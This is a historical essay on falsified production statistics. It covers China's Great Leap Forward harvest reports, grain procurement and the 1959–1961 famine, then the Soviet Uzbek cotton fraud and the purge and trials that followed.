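China once had something closer to an independent check. Jones and Poleman write that Western observers generally considered its agricultural statistics fairly reliable by 1957, when county statisticians had considerable freedom to investigate suspicious figures. China had copied the system from the Soviet Union, and its staff answered to the statistical office above them rather than to local leaders. Zhao reports that statisticians in one Hebei county refused the county party committee's request to investigate the class background of cooperative members, so the committee had to get the information from the police.

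In March 1958, Mao attacked the statistical system for copying Soviet rules and dampening local enthusiasm. Over the following months, the national statistics bureau told local statisticians to spend 90 percent of their time on work for local leaders and to get the party committee's approval before sending figures to Beijing. Local committees could also abolish forms and methods they disliked. Provincial leaders could now order higher harvest figures from the statisticians who were supposed to check them.

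Xue Muqiao, the director of the national bureau, defended the change in public. In June he told statisticians that they worked for other people and should ask those people what figures they needed and how to calculate them. In August the directors of five or six provincial bureaus complained to him that their party committees had ordered them to report false figures and would punish them if they refused. According to his memoirs, cited by Fan and colleagues, Xue advised provincial directors to report whatever agricultural figures their leaders wanted but keep the true ones in case the central government asked for them later.

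This was sensible advice for people who could not refuse, and officials in Tula did much the same two years later. But it helped only if somebody in Beijing asked, and asking would have implied that the published figures were false. A provincial director might also have had no true figures to keep, because his bureau received its data from below, and many of the people who collected them had reasons to lie or had lost their jobs. Cooperative cadres gathered most of the original data in the villages, and in Zhenyuan alone, officials removed more than 870 of them between July and September 1958.

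Some statisticians tried to restore accuracy. Lanxi county in Zhejiang declared November 1958 a month for improving its data. In the spring of 1959 the national statistical bureau submitted 100 reports on problems in the Great Leap, including several in the steel industry. After the leadership turned against critics at Lushan, the bureau apologised for having blown "cold wind" on the Leap. That autumn some 16 million people took part in a survey of crop yields, and many provinces finished such surveys in a single day. Despite its size, the survey was not an independent check, because the participants worked under the same local party committees. The government did not restore central control over statisticians until 1962.

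### From 375 million tons to 200 million

The statistical bureau made the first official correction on 26 August 1959, reducing its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million tons. *Hyping The Numbers* describes the review behind the correction as superficial because the planning official who led it, Jia Tuofu, had to treat the Great Leap as a success. The new figure was still 35 percent above the 185 million tons officially recorded for 1957. On the same day, Zhou Enlai told the legislature's standing committee that agricultural growth of 10 percent was a leap, 15 percent a great leap and 20 percent an exceptionally great leap, which put the corrected harvest well inside the top category.

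The government also cut its target for the 1959 harvest from 525 million tons to 275 million. The old target had been 40 percent above the published harvest for 1958 and more than two and a half times the real one, so it had been raised from a base that included output that did not exist. The next reports were little better. Time's *Red China The Numbers Game* (1959) reported that in October, before the year had ended, Chinese statisticians announced that the country had exceeded its targets for 1959. The government later claimed a 1959 harvest of 270 million tons, when the real one was 170 million.

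In 1961 Zhou ordered another review, and the statistical bureau reduced the 1958 figure to 200 million tons. Later Chinese statistics also use that figure, but it is a reconstruction from damaged records, and *Hyping The Numbers* cites two histories that put the harvest somewhat lower.

Foreigners had noticed early that the figures did not match conditions in China. *Time* reported that officials had just cut grain rations in the cities while claiming a harvest of 375 million tons. Jones and Poleman called even the revised figure of 250 million a substantial overstatement. They estimated the 1958 harvest at 210 million tons, only 5 percent above the later official figure, and credited the increase to good weather rather than the communes.

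By 1962 they knew that China had begun to import millions of tons of grain, which gave them an advantage over anyone who had tried to judge the harvest in 1958. Even so, they were much less accurate about the years after 1958. They put the 1960 harvest at 185 million tons, the same as their figure for 1957, and warned that their estimates were only meant to suggest general levels. Later Chinese statistics give about 143 million tons for 1960.

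## Grain collection and famine in China, 1959–1961

While Chinese officials competed to report record harvests in 1958, the government changed how it set the amount of grain each village owed. Since 1953 the state had been the only legal buyer of grain. Peasants kept some for food, seed and animal feed, paid the agricultural tax and sold the rest to the state at a price it set. Between 1953 and 1957 the state typically procured nearly 30 percent of the harvest. It used this grain to feed the cities, supply provinces that were short and pay for imported machinery. It also sold some back to villages that grew other crops or had lost their harvest to a flood.

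### How a false harvest became a real debt

According to Fan and colleagues, officials estimated the normal harvest of each piece of land from its past yields and kept that estimate fixed from 1955 to 1957. The village owed a set share of the normal harvest, so a better harvest did not raise its quota (the ratchet effect), and neither did exaggerated claims. In 1958 the state began to calculate procurement from the harvest that officials expected in the coming year, so an official who promised a record harvest increased the amount his village owed.

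Suppose a village of 1,000 people harvests 300 tons of grain, sets aside 30 tons for seed and owes the state 30 percent of the harvest its leaders report:

| Tons of grain | Honest report | Report doubled | Report still doubled, harvest down 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harvest | 300 | 300 | 255 |
| Reported harvest | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Procurement | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Seed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Left to eat | 180 | 90 | 45 |
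| Grams per person per day | 490 | 250 | 120 |

If leaders double the harvest they report, villagers have half as much to eat, because all the extra procurement comes out of their food. If the harvest then falls by 15 percent and the leaders are afraid to lower their claim, the ration halves again. The state paid for the grain, but the villagers had no legal market where they could buy any back.

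*Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013), a review of a collection of party documents, reports that in 1959 the state took 39.7 percent of the national grain harvest and kept 28 percent after selling some back to the villages. Both shares were records. The real harvest was 170 million tons, so the state took about 67 million. But the government claimed a harvest of 270 million tons, and 67 million is only 25 percent of that. Anyone in Beijing who believed the claim would have thought the state was taking a smaller share than in the mid-1950s.

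In March 1959 Mao told party leaders that peasants would not rebel as long as procurement stayed below a third of the harvest. Procurement stayed below that level in the published figures, but in the real ones it was well above a third before resale and below a third afterwards. Bernstein points out that Mao did not say whether he meant procurement before or after resale.

Fan and colleagues write in one passage that grain procurement rose 10 percent in 1959, and in another that it rose 14.5 percent. By either figure, the state collected more grain from a harvest that had shrunk by 15 percent.

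### Fewer fields and more exports

In 1958 Mao and other leaders worried about what to do with all the grain they thought they had. Mao proposed sowing less, and the area under grain fell about 9 percent, from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. If yields had stayed the same, this alone would have reduced the harvest by 9 percent, more than half of the actual fall. The true effect was probably smaller, since farmers probably gave up their poorest land first. The area also shrank because millions of people had left farming and fewer remained to sow the fields.

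China's net grain exports also rose, from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 2.7 million in 1958 and 4.16 million in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. The 1959 net exports would have fed 23 million people for a year at 180 kilograms each, the amount each person in the example village ate when its leaders reported honestly. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, net exports were still 2.7 million tons. China's granaries held another 16.5 million tons that year, though the cities presumably depended on some of it.

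Fan and colleagues find no other good explanation for such large exports. World grain prices had not risen significantly, and China had no serious trade deficit. In his book on the famine, discussed in China Law & Policy's *Book Review*, the historian Frank Dikötter argues that the leaders chose to export grain to repay foreign debts. But Fan and colleagues say the largest creditor, the Soviet Union, did not press for repayment until after 1961. They conclude that the leaders exported grain because they believed they had plenty.

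### Lushan and the search for hidden grain

When party leaders met at Lushan in July and August 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter that criticised the Great Leap and the false reports of high yields but did not mention famine. Mao had him purged and began a campaign against "rightists", a label for officials who doubted the Leap. The party applied it to 3.65 million cadres in 1959 and 1960. In May 1961 it emerged that 70 percent of them had been wrongly labelled.

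The campaign began shortly before officials collected the autumn grain, and many soon found that their villages could not deliver the quotas. An official who had reported 600 tons but found only 300 could either admit that his report was false, which would have marked him as a rightist, or accuse the peasants of hiding the other 300. The accusation was believable because peasants did sometimes hide grain from the state. It was also almost impossible to disprove, because searchers who found nothing in a house could say that the family had hidden its grain well.

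Bernstein writes that leaders of Shizhu county, Sichuan, then had party secretaries, brigade leaders and accountants beaten and tortured to make them find the missing grain. When these people returned to their villages, they did the same to the peasants. The secretary of one commune announced that "any cadre who does not take part in beating is a rightist". Between 20 and 50 percent of the people in that commune died. In Liling county, Hunan, leaders of 11 communes denounced 235 people at a party conference and beat 120 of them, three of whom died. A June 1960 report to the province described more than 20 forms of torture and said the violence grew worse at each level down.

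In 1958, officials competing to set records reported false figures to their superiors. A year later, officials passed the consequences down the hierarchy to people who had no one below them to blame. Those who refused to take part in the violence had little protection, but Bernstein thinks that many officials must have refused or resisted in some way, given how many the party accused.

Mao had encouraged harsh collection even before Lushan. In March 1959 he told every province to follow Henan's method, which he summed up as striking first. Within a year, about a million people had died in one Henan prefecture.

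### Why news of hunger rarely reached Beijing

Rising grain prices can reveal a shortage to a government even when its officials do not report one, but the Chinese state had closed the private markets and set the price itself. Newspapers could not have warned of a shortage either, because the party controlled them and filled them with accounts of record harvests. Leaders toured the provinces, but local officials staged what they saw.

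The government had also given up a way of detecting food shortages. Before 1958, a province needed Beijing's permission to sell more grain back to its villages, so a run of requests would have shown where people were short of food. Under a new arrangement, each province owed Beijing a set amount and managed the rest of its grain alone. Provinces that normally received grain could count on a fixed delivery but could ask for more only in a severe emergency.

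A few officials reported shortages in 1959. The central government showed concern but told these officials, who were responsible for the problem, to solve it themselves and confirm that they had done so. Some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their areas had worsened.

Peasants and junior officials wrote letters, but their superiors intercepted many of them. The documents that Bernstein reviews include six cases in which investigators later found that local authorities had opened or withheld letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. In one Guizhou county, the party secretary ordered the police to hold back 100 letters, including one to Mao from a propaganda official about false output figures and mass starvation. The authorities publicly humiliated the official and sentenced him to hard labour. In Shizhu, some villagers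 walked to other counties to post their letters.

In a Sichuan village, a brigade secretary confiscated all the peasants' rations. When a man wrote to the higher authorities asking them to save the villagers' lives, the secretary found out who he was, forged evidence against him and had him savagely beaten. By April 1960, 128 people in the brigade had died of hunger. The letter writers depended on a channel controlled by the people they accused, as did the Soviet informants whose petitions Moscow sent back to the local party.

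### Xinyang

Xinyang, a prefecture in southern Henan, was among the worst-hit places. The South China Morning Post reports that about a million people died there between October 1959 and April 1960 because the local government took their food and forcibly kept them from leaving. Bernstein puts the deaths from hunger and violence at 1.05 million, or 14 percent of the population.

The journalist Yang Jisheng spent years collecting evidence about the famine for his book *Tombstone*. In an account of his work, Michigan Public (2012) reports that the post office in Xinyang prefecture confiscated 1,200 letters asking for help. When postal workers in Guangshan, a county in Xinyang, found an anonymous letter telling Beijing about the deaths, the police began hunting for the writer. Yang adds that the warehouses still held grain.

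Beijing still received some information despite the blocked letters. In February 1960 the party's Central Supervision Committee, a disciplinary body, sent two department heads to Xinyang. They met many obstacles but concluded in May that there had been 700,000 "abnormal deaths", according to another account in the South China Morning Post. The party chief of Henan later admitted that there had been more than a million.

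Mao appears to have learned about Xinyang only in October 1960, when a report shocked him. Fan and colleagues give the date as 24 October. If both accounts are correct, investigators from a central party body had counted hundreds of thousands of deaths five months before the news reached him. Whatever the cause, the delay occurred within Beijing or between Beijing and the province.

Mao blamed the disaster on "bad people" who had taken power and on remnants of feudalism, and he ordered investigations of lower officials. Few of those responsible in Xinyang were punished severely. The authorities arrested one county chief and criticised two others. Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's party chief, kept his post for a time but received a three-year sentence in 1963 for dereliction of duty. Thirty years later he said the provincial government had limited the punishments to protect itself.

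The discovery changed policy. Mao sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, probably because he no longer trusted official reports. The guards had no harvest to account for, so they were the closest he had to independent observers. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, then second in the leadership, spent two months in his native Hunan and learned how badly people were starving. That year the government imported 5.8 million tons of grain, reduced procurement and began sending workers back to the villages. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.12 million in 1960 to 2.12 million in 1961, even though villages kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the previous three years.

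### A test of what Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues try to infer what Mao and his ministers believed in 1959 from what different levels of government did with the grain. Beijing decided how much left each province. Provincial officials ran the granaries from day to day and decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to the villages. If Beijing knew where people were starving, it should have taken less grain from those provinces, and if provincial officials knew, they should have resold more.

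The study uses data for each province from 1954 to 1966. It measures grain transfers and resale by how far they differed from their average in 1955–1957, and it measures the severity of the famine in four ways:

- The fall in grain output, according to figures that statisticians corrected after the famine.
- The rise in the official death rate.
- The shortage of people born in each famine year, as counted in the 1990 census.
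- The death rate of children aged one to six, calculated from a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women.

Fan and colleagues estimate the link between severity and each kind of grain movement separately for each year. They control for population, urbanisation, total procurement, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces. They run each comparison with and without a further control for the share of party members in the population, a rough measure of how radical a province was, which makes eight versions.

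The results are easiest to read when the measure is lost output. In the version without the control for party membership, a province that lost 100 tons of output saw these changes:

| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tons) | Grain resold to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | no clear change | +13 |
| 1959 | no clear change | +15 |
| 1960 | no clear change | +11 |
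| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods damaged the harvest in several provinces, Beijing took less grain from the provinces that had lost more. After the 1954 floods, procurement in Hubei fell from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million, and the province, which normally sent grain elsewhere, received 450,000 tons. In 1959 and 1960 Beijing no longer made this adjustment, although provincial officials still sent extra grain to villages that had lost more of their harvest.

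Results are similar with the other measures. Resale was significantly higher in worse-hit provinces in seven of the eight versions for both 1959 and 1960. Transfers did not fall significantly in either year in any version. For 1961 they fell in seven of the eight, though three of those results are only marginally significant. Provinces with a worse famine sent out more grain in 1959 in all six versions that use deaths or missing births.

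This last result is hard to interpret because taking grain away also causes deaths. A province may have had a severe famine in 1959 because Beijing took so much grain, and this effect could have hidden a slight reduction in transfers for the worst-hit provinces. Lost output is a better measure for this purpose, since removing grain after a harvest cannot make that harvest smaller. Transfers showed no clear response to lost output in 1959 either, which strengthens the case that Beijing did not adjust them.

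The resale figures are good evidence that provincial officials knew about the shortages. They had to misreport their stocks to hand out grain, and they could not hand out much without Beijing noticing. Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later said that local officials had commonly used stored grain without telling the central government. Provincial governments therefore both hid the shortage from Beijing and secretly tried to relieve it, but they replaced only a small part of what the villages had lost.

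It is harder to infer what Beijing knew from what it did. Fan and colleagues assume that Beijing would have helped if it had known about the famine and that it could have moved the grain in time. The relief effort of 1961 supports the assumption about transport. But a government that knew and decided not to help would have produced the same figures for 1959 and 1960 as one that did not know.

They defend the assumption on several grounds. Beijing had helped after earlier floods. Peasants were the party's main supporters, and Mao knew that famines had led to revolts that brought down dynasties. The famine weakened him politically once the party discussed it openly in 1962. He also reversed most of his policies after learning of it, which he would have had less reason to do if he had accepted the deaths all along. These arguments are sensible, but the leaders' behaviour in 1954 and 1956 is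 a good guide to 1959 only if their priorities had not changed.

The study is a preliminary draft from 2016, and it contains other errors besides the two figures for procurement. It dates the Lushan conference to November 1959, puts the large grain imports of 1961 in 1962 in one passage, and describes the resale results for 1959 and 1960 as more consistent than its tables show. These errors are in the text rather than the tables and do not overturn the main result, but the draft deserves less confidence than a published study that others have checked.

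### Did Mao know enough to act?

Bernstein gives the strongest reasons to doubt that Beijing was simply ignorant. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Hui county, Gansu, 795 people had already died. In October 1958 Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan, and in the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

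In an earlier study, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned. In late 1958 Mao condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and he recognised that they did so for fear of being labelled rightists. After Lushan he started a harsher campaign against rightists and brought back the policies he had criticised. In the spring of 1960 he again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply enough pressure to stop them.

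Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), writing that Mao received many reports of conditions in the countryside, knew about the suffering and pushed for still more grain. Some scholars also cite Mao's remark of March 1959 that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole because Mao made it while arguing against spreading resources too evenly, had spoken just as casually about half of humanity dying in a nuclear war, and was worrying about hungry people shortly afterwards. But Bernstein adds that subordinates may have taken Mao literally. A poster in Shandong soon claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

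Other evidence suggests that people in the capital knew something about the food shortages. Kung and Zhou (2020) argue that high officials' sympathy for their home areas affected the course of the famine. To favour their home areas, these officials would have needed some idea that people there were short of food.

The documents and the grain data are compatible if Mao knew only part of what was happening. Before Lushan, he knew that people were starving in some places, but he probably did not know that the national harvest had fallen by 15 percent, or that ten million people would die in 1960. He could have found out much sooner, but he had punished officials for the kind of report he needed. False figures gave him reason to think that hunger was local and that a province with a bumper harvest could deal with it, but they do not excuse him for making truthful reports so dangerous.

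Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county data on deaths, output and weather to argue against putting all the blame on Mao and the central leadership. He accepts that the leaders' zeal contributed significantly to the deaths but finds it unconvincing to dismiss the role of local officials. In Shizhu, a county in Sichuan, officials tortured villagers and blocked their letters.

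### Other causes of the famine

Some explanations of the famine do not depend on false reports. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argue that the procurement system was too rigid. They start from the puzzling fact that more people died in provinces that grew more food per person, and they estimate that villages on average had enough grain to avoid a severe famine.

An invented example shows how rigid quotas could have this effect even when output is reported accurately. Suppose two provinces each need 90 tons of grain to feed their villages. One normally harvests 150 tons and delivers 60, and the other harvests 100 and delivers 10. If both harvests fall by 20 percent and the quotas stay the same, the first province keeps 60 tons and the second keeps 70, so hunger is worse in the more productive province.

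Fan and colleagues reply that the system had been flexible before 1959. In each year from 1954 to 1958, procurement fell by between 24 and 31 tons for every 100 tons of output a province lost. It showed no clear response in 1959 and 1960, then fell by 17 tons per 100 tons lost in 1961. A permanent defect in the system cannot explain why it stopped adjusting for exactly two years. But slow adjustment could have been far more harmful when nearly every province lost output at once, since Beijing could no longer take more grain from some provinces to spare others. False reports and rigid quotas probably made each other worse.

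Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang emphasise the diversion of resources from farming to industry. About 41 million workers left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million moved to the cities. The diversion helps explain why harvests fell, and it left the state with more city workers to feed from the smaller harvests. It does not explain why the government exported record amounts of grain at the same time. This account is compatible with the one based on false output reports, because leaders who believed in a huge surplus could see little danger in moving another 23 million rural workers to the cities in 1959 and 1960.

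James Kung and Shuo Chen argued in 2011 that career incentives led provincial leaders to collect too much grain. They found that provinces led by alternate members of the party's Central Committee collected more than those led by full members, who ranked just above the alternates and had less to gain from promotion. Such leaders did not need to lie, because the grain they delivered was real. Weighing it accurately would have confirmed their success even as villagers in their provinces starved.

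However, the American Political Science Review warned in 2023 that its article *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The notice has the same title as the article. The original data are no longer available. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials who ranked close to the line between the two kinds of membership, and again found that rank affected procurement. The argument now depends mainly on Kung's test.

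Local officials made the false reports, but the targets that Beijing set may have mattered as well. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2017) study the grain yields that the central government demanded of most counties from 1958. All of the targets seemed unrealistically high, but they depended on a county's location, so neighbouring counties across a boundary could face different targets for similar land. They use these differences to study how the targets contributed to the famine.

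In its official account, the Communist Party admits policy mistakes but also blames the weather. Liu Shaoqi attributed 30 percent of the disaster to nature and 70 percent to people. Quartz reports that Yang Jisheng distrusts the official figures on natural disasters because local officials could exaggerate droughts and floods to avoid blame for the deaths. Officials reported 15 percent more damaged land in 1961 than in 1960, yet the harvest was nearly 3 percent bigger. Bramall also found that the weather played only a minor role in Sichuan.

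False reports explain the famine as a whole better than they explain why some provinces suffered more than others. Sichuan, Anhui and Guizhou were among the worst-hit provinces. Guangdong was not, although it had exaggerated its 1958 harvest more than any of them. Jilin exaggerated least and suffered only a modest famine, but across the provinces, exaggeration and the severity of famine were only loosely related. How much grain a province had left depended on what it had claimed in 1958, how much Beijing demanded, and how violently local officials collected the grain.

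### How many people died

Fan and colleagues estimate about 17 million famine deaths: about 1 million in 1958, 4.08 million in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961. Their total is near the low end of the studies they cite, which range from 16 to 30 million. The political scientist James C. Scott, writing in the London Review of Books, gives a range of 30 to 45 million. Yang estimates 36 million, which he considers conservative, according to ChinaFile. Dikötter's figure of 45 million is higher than most specialists accept.

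These are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The official death rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 per thousand in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, the difference of 14.6 per thousand comes to 9.6 million excess deaths in 1960. If officials failed to record a fifth of all deaths in both years, the estimate rises to about 12 million. If they recorded every death in 1957 but missed a fifth in 1960, it rises to almost 14 million.

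Deaths may well have been undercounted, because many of the officials who recorded them had reason to hide them. In Xinyang, the death count rose from 700,000 to more than a million after investigators from Beijing had finished their work.

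## False cotton reports in Uzbekistan since the 1970s

In Soviet Uzbekistan, false reports led the central government to pay for cotton that did not exist, whereas in China false harvest figures left villages owing grain they had never grown. The scandal that followed in Uzbekistan, known as the cotton affair, lasted from 1983 to 1989 and led to what Cucciolla (2023), in *Lo scandalo del cotone*, calls the largest purge in the Soviet Union after Stalin.

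### A target of six million tons

According to Shokirova's *Ak Altın'ın Kara Kaderi* (2022), the Russian Empire introduced American cotton to Central Asia in the 1870s to spend less foreign currency on imports. Soviet planners expanded the crop much further. Under Sharof Rashidov, who led Uzbekistan's Communist Party from 1959 to 1983, cotton took up two thirds of the republic's farmland. Uzbekistan lies further north than other cotton producers, and its harvests vary a lot with the weather. Planners still demanded more cotton each year and made no allowance for bad weather or exhausted soil.

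For the five-year plan that began in 1976, Moscow demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year. Cucciolla (2017), in *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, writes that the political stability and legitimacy of Uzbekistan's ruling elite came to depend on reaching this target, whatever the consequences. Moscow relied on local leaders to keep the republics loyal and tolerated a good deal in return, and Rashidov was the go-between for Uzbekistan.

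The republic also had a material reason to report success, because Moscow tied spending on its infrastructure to meeting the cotton plan. District and provincial leaders were responsible for the total output of their areas, as in Ryazan. Each ton a farm falsely reported counted towards its quota and could also bring in money. Nobody could safely argue that the target was too high, since the state punished criticism of cotton.

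Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships* describes the usual arrangement in the Soviet republics, in which a first secretary from the local majority had a Russian or Ukrainian deputy who controlled appointments and kept the republic subordinate to Moscow. But like other superiors, this deputy was hardly an independent check on harvest reports.

### From the farm to the mill

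False reports of cotton are harder to hide than false reports of potatoes, because missing potatoes can be presumed eaten. Raw cotton goes from the farm to a collection point, then to a ginning plant that separates the fibre from the seeds, and finally to a textile mill. Someone has to remove the missing weight from the records at one of these stages.

Accounts of the scandal describe the bribes between senior officials in far more detail than the paperwork. The following steps are therefore a reconstruction from the way cotton is processed, not from case files. Suppose a farm delivers 85 tons of raw cotton and gets credit for 100:

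| Stage | False record | Who has to accept it | How the missing cotton can leave the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Report of 100 tons picked and delivered | Foreman and farm chairman | It passes to the collection point on paper |
| Collection point | Weighing receipt for 100 tons | Weigher and manager | It passes to the ginning plant on paper |
| Ginning plant | Stock record of 100 tons | Plant director | As dirt, moisture or processing waste |
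| Textile mill | Receipt for fibre that never arrived | Mill director | As spinning waste or lower-grade fibre |

Roughly a third of the weight of raw cotton is fibre, so if the plant records 100 tons of raw cotton but receives only 85, it should have about 33 tons of fibre on paper but produces only 28. The director could report the true 28 tons and blame the poor yield on dirty or damp cotton. If he reported 33, he would need a mill to sign for five tons that he could not send. The mill could record those five tons as waste, or record good fibre as a lower grade, which loses more weight in cleaning and spinning, to make a large loss look normal.

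If anyone in the chain needed a bribe to go along with the false figures, it was probably the mill's managers. The farm and the ginning plant both benefit from a higher figure, but the mill ends up short of fibre for its own plan, like the Soviet buyers who signed for missing steel.

The known arrests and convictions are consistent with this reconstruction but do not confirm its details. Pasilov's *"Cotton case" in Uzbekistan* lists collective farm chairmen, foremen and cotton factory directors among those the courts punished. In early 1984 the KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested cotton factory directors in Russia as well as Uzbekistan, which suggests that investigators suspected collusion beyond the republic.

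At least some of the false reporting began with the republic's leaders. Rashidov died in October 1983, and his successor, Inomjon Usmankhodzhaev, promised at his grave that the republic would produce six million tons. *Up Against the "Mafia"* (Loshak 1988), a Moscow newspaper's profile of the chief investigator, reports that Usmankhodzhaev then told the head of the republic's government to add 240,000 tons to the reported harvest. If this is true, the republic announced a total first, and officials lower down then had to produce receipts that added up to it.

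### The investigators' figures

Loshak's profile contains the best-known claim about the size of the fraud. It states that false additions totaled nearly a million tons in the year of Usmankhodzhaev's promise, and that officials embezzled a quarter of a billion rubles of the money received for them. If the republic reported about six million tons that year, about a sixth of the reported harvest would not have existed.

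In June 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) also reported that Moscow had paid for nearly a million tons of non-existent cotton. This is weak confirmation, because the newspaper may well have taken the number from the same investigation.

In *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization*, Cucciolla (2017) gives a much lower annual figure. Drawing on earlier historians, he writes that the Soviet state paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of non-existent Uzbek cotton every year, and that the fraud cost it almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983.

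The two annual figures may describe the same fraud, one measured in raw cotton and the other in fibre. A million tons of raw cotton would yield about 330,000 tons of fibre, which is within Cucciolla's range. Cucciolla does not specify whether he means fibre, but the prices also suggest it. Four billion rubles over eight years is 500 million a year, or about 1,500 to 1,850 rubles for each ton in his range. A more detailed version of the claim for 1983 has the state paying 757 million rubles for 981,000 tons, or about 770 rubles a ton. The prices are closer if Cucciolla's tons are fibre, because each then represents about three tons of raw cotton. If his figures are for raw cotton, the false tonnage in 1983 was about three times that of an ordinary year.

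All these numbers are best treated as prosecution claims. Historians have repeated them, but neither Loshak nor Cucciolla gives a count of stocks at the ginning plants and mills that a reader could use to check the missing tonnage. The investigators also stood to benefit from a bigger case.

### Bribery in Bukhara, not satellites

Two of the better accounts, Loshak's and Cucciolla's, trace the cotton affair to a 1983 corruption case in Bukhara, a province in the west of the republic. A popular story says instead that the fraud came to light when spy satellites photographed empty cotton fields, but no good evidence supports it. Facts and Details' *Late Soviet Period in Uzbekistan* repeats the story without attributing the discovery to anyone.

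Satellite photographs would also have been a poor way to find this kind of fraud. They can show whether a field has cotton in it, but not what a collection point wrote on its receipts. If five sixths of the reported cotton was real, most of the fields were full. Photographs might have revealed a large gap between declared and planted land, but officials could overstate the weight of the harvest without declaring extra fields. In Denau in the 1950s, Uzbek officials had declared less land than they planted, to make their yields per hectare look better.

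The prosecutor general's office in Moscow sent Telman Gdlyan to Uzbekistan in the spring of 1983 to investigate bribe-taking by police and trade officials in Bukhara. When Rashidov, who was still in power, learned who had exposed the bribery, he got the leaders of the republic's KGB removed. Loshak writes that Gdlyan's team was lucky in its first year, because the local factions were fighting one another and did not take it seriously. The team eventually grew to more than a hundred people, who sometimes travelled by military helicopter or on tickets in other people's names.

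### The purge and the trials

Cucciolla divides the affair into three phases. In 1983 and 1984 investigators worked quietly and the republic's leadership stayed largely in place. In June 1984 the Uzbek party, under pressure from Moscow, endorsed a harsh campaign against corruption in every branch of farming and industry. By January 1985 the party had removed 10 of the 13 provincial first secretaries and 260 city and district secretaries. Officials sent anonymous denunciations to the Central Committee, and many used the campaign against their rivals.

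In the third phase, from 1986, Moscow sent hundreds of mostly Russian officials to replace Uzbeks in senior posts. Gdlyan and his deputy, Nikolai Ivanov, became celebrities, and the press followed their fight against what it called the Uzbek mafia. By the official count, the affair involved more than 20,000 people. The political scientist Donald Carlisle put the number affected directly or indirectly at more than 58,000. By comparison, the 1946–47 campaign against false plan reports involved 160 trials in the whole Soviet Union.

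Some of the sentences were severe. The authorities executed two Uzbek officials in about 1986, and in 1988 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, reduced three other death sentences to 20 years in prison. Yuri Churbanov, a former deputy interior minister and the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, received 12 years for his part in the wider corruption. When his trial opened, his lawyer warned the court not to use one defendant to judge everything that had gone wrong under Brezhnev (*Soviet 'Cotton Mafia' in Spotlight*, Los Angeles Times).

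Even a purge on this scale did not give Moscow control of the local courts. In the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*, a prosecutor named Gaidanov complained that courts dropped charges, ignored testimony and deferred sentences, and that people forged court orders. Investigators later accused Usmankhodzhaev, who had led the republic through the anti-corruption campaign of 1984, of ordering false cotton reports himself.

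### Charges against the investigators

In September 1989 the Uzbek party newspaper *Pravda Vostoka* published an interview with the Soviet deputy prosecutor general, who accused Gdlyan and Ivanov of extorting confessions, including by torture. The newspaper had previously condemned the officials they were pursuing. That month the republic's government also set up a commission to review the cotton cases. It examined more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners.

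The accusers had interests of their own. The party had good reason to discredit Gdlyan and Ivanov, who by then were alleging that members of its leadership in Moscow had colluded with the Uzbek officials. The new Uzbek leadership wanted to rebuild its support among local officials. But a charge of torture from a senior member of the investigators' own service is serious, whatever his motives.

If the confessions were coerced, the claim that the republic falsified its harvests is more secure than the claims about who took how much money. A coerced confession is nearly worthless as proof that one official paid another in cash, because such payments leave few other traces. Investigators can establish that cotton is missing, however, by comparing receipts with stocks.

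### Theft or a quota that forced people to lie

Gdlyan's team saw the affair as organised theft by almost the whole ruling class of the republic. Loshak describes officials who sold decorations, posts and party cards, and a Bukhara party secretary with trunks of money and heaps of gold coins. The court that tried this secretary heard that Rashidov alone had received 300,000 rubles from the province. In one village, investigators found that the collective farm had not paid wages for six months, so its workers apparently did not gain from the false cotton reports.

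Islom Karimov, who became the republic's party leader in 1989 and its president in 1990, later presented the affair as repression by a colonial power that had forced Uzbekistan to grow cotton and then punished it for failing to grow enough. A party congress in June 1990 called the investigations terror and mass repression. Others compared them to Stalin's purges of 1937 or to genocide. The republic's supreme court took up the position of defendants who had had no choice but to obey their superiors, and its decision led to a dispute with the Soviet supreme court.

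Cucciolla shows that this account served the people who promoted it. Until 1989 the Uzbek press had condemned the falsification, and people in the republic had not thought of it as a colony. Karimov needed to justify a break with Moscow that he had neither planned nor particularly wanted, and to win over the local elite that the purge had humiliated. Cucciolla concludes that later versions badly distorted the affair. He does not side with the investigators either, and describes the mid-1980s purge as a kind of paranoid witch-hunt. He also notes in his thesis that only part of the corruption concerned cotton and that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

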